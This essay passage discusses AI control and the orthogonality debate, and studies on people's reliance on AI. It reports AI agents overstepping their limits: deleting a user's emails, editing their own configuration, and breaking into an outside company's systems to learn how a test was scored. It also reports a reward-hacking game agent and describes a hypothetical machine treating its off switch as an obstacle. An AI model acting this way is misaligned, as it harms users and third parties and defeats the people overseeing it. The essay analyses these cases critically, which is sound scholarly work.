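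Some researchers hope that AI systems that interact for long enough will learn to cooperate without imposed rules. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over longer periods or under weaker constraints. Free people mostly cooperate, but they have courts and police to enforce rules.

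Someone with rights can still be subject to a good deal of control. A surgeon has full human rights, but she needs a licence, colleagues can report her and the hospital can suspend her. Nobody calls this slavery, because it restricts what she may do to patients and leaves her free to think, object and resign. A thinking machine could work under similar restrictions. Switching it off is harder to justify morally than suspending a surgeon, who stays alive. It could resemble anaesthesia or killing, depending on whether anyone would ever start the machine again.

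### Control and creativity

Researchers who build open-ended systems, which keep producing new things that people can learn from, already have to decide how closely to direct them. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can come apart:

- the designer's ideal objective, such as a helpful and intelligent machine
- the explicit incentives that the designer builds into the search
- the incentives of the agents that the search produces

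They illustrate this by imagining that evolution had aimed at beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who want sex and use birth control. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually close to what the designer wants. In an open-ended search, the designer is more like an economic regulator, who sets the conditions and hopes for good results.

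Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other a central agency controls what they study and what they may tell each other. The free society will probably discover more, possibly including better weapons, and the controlled one may discover very little. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement and make few confident recommendations, but they suggest small experiments, such as running a search for as many different behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

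Sheth and colleagues describe how a safety judgement can go out of date. Let R(t, T) be the risk that an observer who has seen a system's first t products assigns to product number T, and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. The judgement fails if, for some t < t′ < T:

R(t, t′) ≤ ε but R(t, T) > ε

An open-ended system's earlier product can pass a test that a later one fails. Sheth and colleagues connect this with the fact that such a system's products become harder to predict. But a surprising product need not be harmful. If a toymaker adds one more mechanism to the toys each month, someone who has stopped looking at them will always be surprised by the later ones, but all the toys may be safe.

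The other half of the definition of open-endedness, that an observer can learn from what the system produces, also helps supervisors. An inspector who has seen every toy so far will find only one unfamiliar mechanism in the next, but an inspector who stops looking soon falls behind. Supervisors therefore have to keep checking as long as the system keeps producing. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation for this reason, and suggest limiting how much each product may differ from the last. Hughes and colleagues note that the danger is greater when an open-ended system acts directly on its surroundings. Supervisors have more time to catch a bad idea if the system must submit it for review before acting.

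According to Sheth and colleagues, speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This is a plausible rule of thumb, because people need time to study unfamiliar things. But Sheth and colleagues don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, and mathematics seems to be an exception. The proof checker Lean can check a new proof quickly, so a system can produce original proofs at speed and have the false ones rejected. Nobody has a comparable checker for harm, so the trade-off is probably real in most work where mistakes hurt people. Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in drug discovery.

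The 2026 version of their paper adds incidents involving OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. One agent had instructions to ask before acting, but it lost them when the software condensed its working text. It began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another reportedly set up a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present such cases as early signs of what open-ended systems might do. The email case is poor evidence of that, because the agent had no new idea and was still pursuing its user's task, but it shows that people can lose control of a machine that does not think in Deutsch's sense.

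## Whether a machine that is only intelligent stays under control

A machine that can't think in Arendt's or Deutsch's sense may well not choose its own goals, but that doesn't mean it will stay within the limits people set while it pursues the goals they gave it. Many people conflate these two claims. Despite cases like the deleted emails, they find it reassuring that machines may be unable to think in either sense, because they reason that a machine that never asks what its work is for will remain a tool and do what its owner wants.

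Some philosophers offer another reassurance, arguing that a machine clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to notice that its goal was bad.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the opposite, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't restrict the position on the other. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to work out the means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more intelligent than any human and turns the whole Earth, including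 the people who built it, into paperclips.

Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any other goal. Someone who denies this has to say that for some goal, no efficient machine could ever have it, even if a rich society spent a million years trying to build one, which is very hard to believe. But Armstrong's claim is about which machines could exist, not which goals are likely in the machines that companies build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only that a machine's skill at reaching goals doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

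*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. The paper looks to evolution for the connection between them. Animals probably did evolve their ability to learn and reason to meet needs they already had, but it doesn't follow that the ability can serve only those needs, since someone who can plan a hunt can also plan a robbery.

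### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out what they take to be the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity:

1. A superintelligent machine is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They think each premise is true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. If so, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true.

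The first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain that matters, and humans can step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game, or may abandon it to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

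The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, where the agent can't revise the reward it is given.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They think the second premise is false if both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a machine that surpasses people in every domain should be able to do the same.

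If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs that play Go far better than any human already exist, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, which requires it to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this would stop there. They say the standard argument arbitrarily allows the program to conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

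They don't conclude that AI is safe. A highly capable instrumental system could still cause enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

Their own example of the general weakens the argument, however. She is very good at redefining the problem and changes her mind about which battles matter, but only to win a war that her government told her to fight. She could do this brilliantly without ever asking whether the war is just. Looking beyond the immediate task is a different ability from questioning the final goal, and a machine would need only the first to see the off switch as an obstacle to its goal.

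### The paperclip machine considers its goal

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through four ways in which a superintelligent machine might keep a terrible goal:

- It can't reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a machine that surpasses us in every domain can do whatever we can.
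- It can reflect on them but doesn't. He leaves this open. People seem to step back from their lives more than other animals do, so a superintelligence might do so even more, or this might depend on how its designers built it.
- It reflects but doesn't revise them. He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, since in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

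He defends the third possibility by imagining that the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, keeping its present goal is nearly always the better choice.

A machine that is only intelligent can sometimes have reason to give up its final goal. Suppose a more powerful machine captures one whose final goal is to make paperclips, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. If the captive agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The captive reflects on its goal, calculates that agreeing will leave more paperclips, and replaces the goal for that reason alone.

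Häggström also answers the complaint about the arbitrary line. A thought may be "accessible" to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it, or can come to accept it as true. A superintelligence can consider any thought we can, but its greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent Go player will see that. If "bad" means "reduces the world's pleasure compared with its suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it never cared about pleasure.

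This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on how Häggström defines a goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that the goal of such a machine would always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximise them. By this reasoning, a machine could never count as having given up its final goal for a worthier one.

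Häggström admits some circularity here. His reasoning would fail, he says, if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but gives it some probability, which in his view lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare us. If morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace human brains with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

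### What the authors answered

Müller and Cannon posted their paper online for discussion, and readers raised many of the same objections. A commenter with the initials VCM, evidently Vincent C. Müller, replied to several of them. One reader offered AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as a superintelligence whose goal never changes. Müller agreed with another reader that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that a machine could reason about its goals and still keep them. One reader thought instrumental intelligence would be enough to take control, but Müller replied that such intelligence would be very limited. He thought a machine would need a fairly high degree of generality to threaten humanity, and that this degree would rule out orthogonality.

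He also conceded that the standard argument may not need the claim that a superintelligence would definitely be out of control, since most people who worry about AI say only that it could be. And he admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether an agent must hold some goal fixed to judge the rest.

One of his replies restates the argument without using "intelligence" in two premises. The premises are that humanity is at risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of control and can have any goals, and that there is such a prospect. The conclusion is that humanity is at risk. This version is valid, and Müller still questions whether a superintelligent system could both be out of control and have any goals. That question is more useful than whether "intelligence" has changed its meaning. But he can't answer it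 without the theory of goals he says he lacks, because he would have to show that a machine able to outwit us would also be motivated to change its goal.

### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that critics of the orthogonality thesis often attack a claim that isn't part of it. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and give excellent moral advice without wanting to follow that advice itself.

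The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be connected to learning to respond to its other features. If so, a machine that became very good at solving problems might develop moral sensitivity by default. Dung replies that this would give the machine an ability but not a motive. His reply is sound if moral sensitivity means only giving correct moral answers, but if it includes being moved by suffering, the machine would already have the motive.

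Other philosophers argue directly from knowledge to motive. Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 65% thought that there are moral facts. If both views are right, it seems that a superintelligence that knows the moral facts must want to act on them.

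Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics can say exactly what anyone should do in any situation but feels no pull to do it herself. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but say she isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because she only uses the words as other people do. So if a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the declaration wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting."

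He also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in current AI. Developers can use the same reinforcement learning methods to train a system towards almost any reward, however silly. In 2016 OpenAI described a system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It learned to score more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race.

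A trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on, so developers may not be able to give it any goal they like. We can't be certain of a system's goals from its intelligence or its training reward, which makes it harder to be confident that it will stay under control.

Language models give some grounds for optimism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that they understand morality and instructions well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. A model asked to cut the average wait at a clinic will not normally propose locking the doors. This is an important difference from the paperclip machine, which exploits loopholes in its instructions. But a system that understands what people meant may still not act on it, and we find out whether it does by observing its behaviour.

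### Whether reflection gives a reason to change

The doctor at the clinic could question the waiting-time target because she also cared about her patients. If she had cared only about waiting time, she could have reflected on the target at length and found no reason to drop it. An agent that examines its goal can find a reason to change it only if the agent also cares about something else, or if moral facts can motivate it regardless of what it cares about.

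Dung suggests that people may be less flexible than they appear, because our truly final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this view, because they still feel the drive for food but override it for something that matters more to them. Häggström thinks human flexibility may partly reflect confusion about what we want. Sometimes it does, but a woman who can't decide between a job abroad and looking after her father may be quite clear that she wants both.

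*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) questions whether even the paperclip machine would have to keep its goal. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If the machine stops caring about paperclips on Tuesday, it no longer has that goal, so at no point is it irrationally failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right if the goal just fades. It is less convincing if the machine has to do something to change the goal, such as rewriting its own code, because while it is deciding it still wants paperclips and can foresee that the change will lead to fewer of them.

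Reflection may change a machine's goal, but the direction depends on what else the machine cares about. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion to picture a machine that keeps revising its goal until it reaches one it is content with. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the machine could settle on almost any goal, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, it could settle on only one. There might also be a moderate number of such goals, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would need to start the machine close to a good one. A language model may well be in this position, since it has learned from people with many different concerns. Either way, developers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to correct a goal they got wrong.

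### Pursuing a given goal too well

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scoring them.

An agent can do this without ever asking whether a high score is worth having, because finding out how a test is marked is a means of doing well in it. The incident therefore shows that a system can go far outside its limits while its goal stays much as people set it. It isn't evidence that the agents had begun to think in Arendt's or Deutsch's sense, or that they can't, since people who can question their aims also cheat in exams. METR also had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, which can be misleading.

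The incident also bears on Müller and Cannon's question about why a machine that looks beyond its task would stop before questioning the task. The agents looked well beyond the problems they had been set, but if METR is right about the motive, they were still looking for something connected with the score. One incident with today's systems can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but it does show that a system can look beyond its task without questioning the task, as the general does.

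*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claims more broadly that almost any goal could cause a catastrophe through the instrumental goals it leads to. Most instrumental goals are harmless, such as writing better posts to gain blog subscribers. But nearly every goal is also easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and people may need to withhold resources from a machine or interfere with it. "Almost any" may be too strong for modest goals, since a program that has to book one appointment gains little from more computing power.

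Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) argues that such thought experiments reveal more about our own intuitions and fears than about AI. That may be true of the paperclips, but the practical problem also arises in ordinary settings. Suppose the clinic lets its rota program send messages and cancel bookings, and tells it to cut the average wait. Patients with complicated illnesses take longest and hold up everybody behind them, so the program follows its instructions exactly and cancels their appointments. Whether or not the program thinks, the clinic could have prevented this by withholding the power to cancel or by requiring a person to approve each cancellation.

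A machine that never questions its goal has some advantages for its supervisors, since it won't adopt a cause of its own and refuse to work. But it also won't refuse an order that a decent employee would refuse, so someone else has to judge whether the goal is good.

### Whether people will go on judging

In the opening pages of *The Human Condition* (1958), which *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial* quotes at length, Arendt worried that people might lose the ability to understand what they were able to do, and would then need machines to think and speak for them. If know-how and thought became permanently separated, she wrote, we would become "helpless slaves, not so much of our machines as of our know-how". Her warning is that people would do whatever had become technically possible without asking whether they should, not that machines would rebel.

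Researchers have begun to measure whether reliance on AI weakens people's own abilities. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. The study was not randomized, and the centres were doing many more examinations in the second period, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

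Randomised experiments have found similar effects on learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Their practice scores improved even more, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

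Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted programmers averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who let it write the code. The sample was small, and because the quiz came straight after the task, the study can't show what happens over a career.

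These studies are about skill, but a supervisor also needs to notice when the machine is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people did 25 percentage points better than those without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done helped, but didn't remove the effect.

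These studies are fairly strong evidence that people check less when a machine offers them an answer, at least in short tasks. None of them measured what Arendt was worried about. The adenoma, mathematics and puzzle tasks all had right answers that somebody else had settled, and nobody asked the participants whether the task was worth doing. People who accept a wrong answer to a puzzle may well accept a badly chosen target too, but that is a guess.

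Researchers could test whether relying on AI weakens the judgement that control depends on at hospitals like the clinic. They could give managers a plan that shortens the average wait by neglecting the sickest patients, and tell a randomly chosen half that an AI system recommends it. If fewer managers in that half asked whether waiting time was the right thing to measure, that would suggest reliance on AI was weakening their judgement. The experiment with the hints suggests that the design of the software would matter too. A program that showed managers which patients would wait longer under its plan, and left the choice to them, might do much less damage than one that only recommended the plan.
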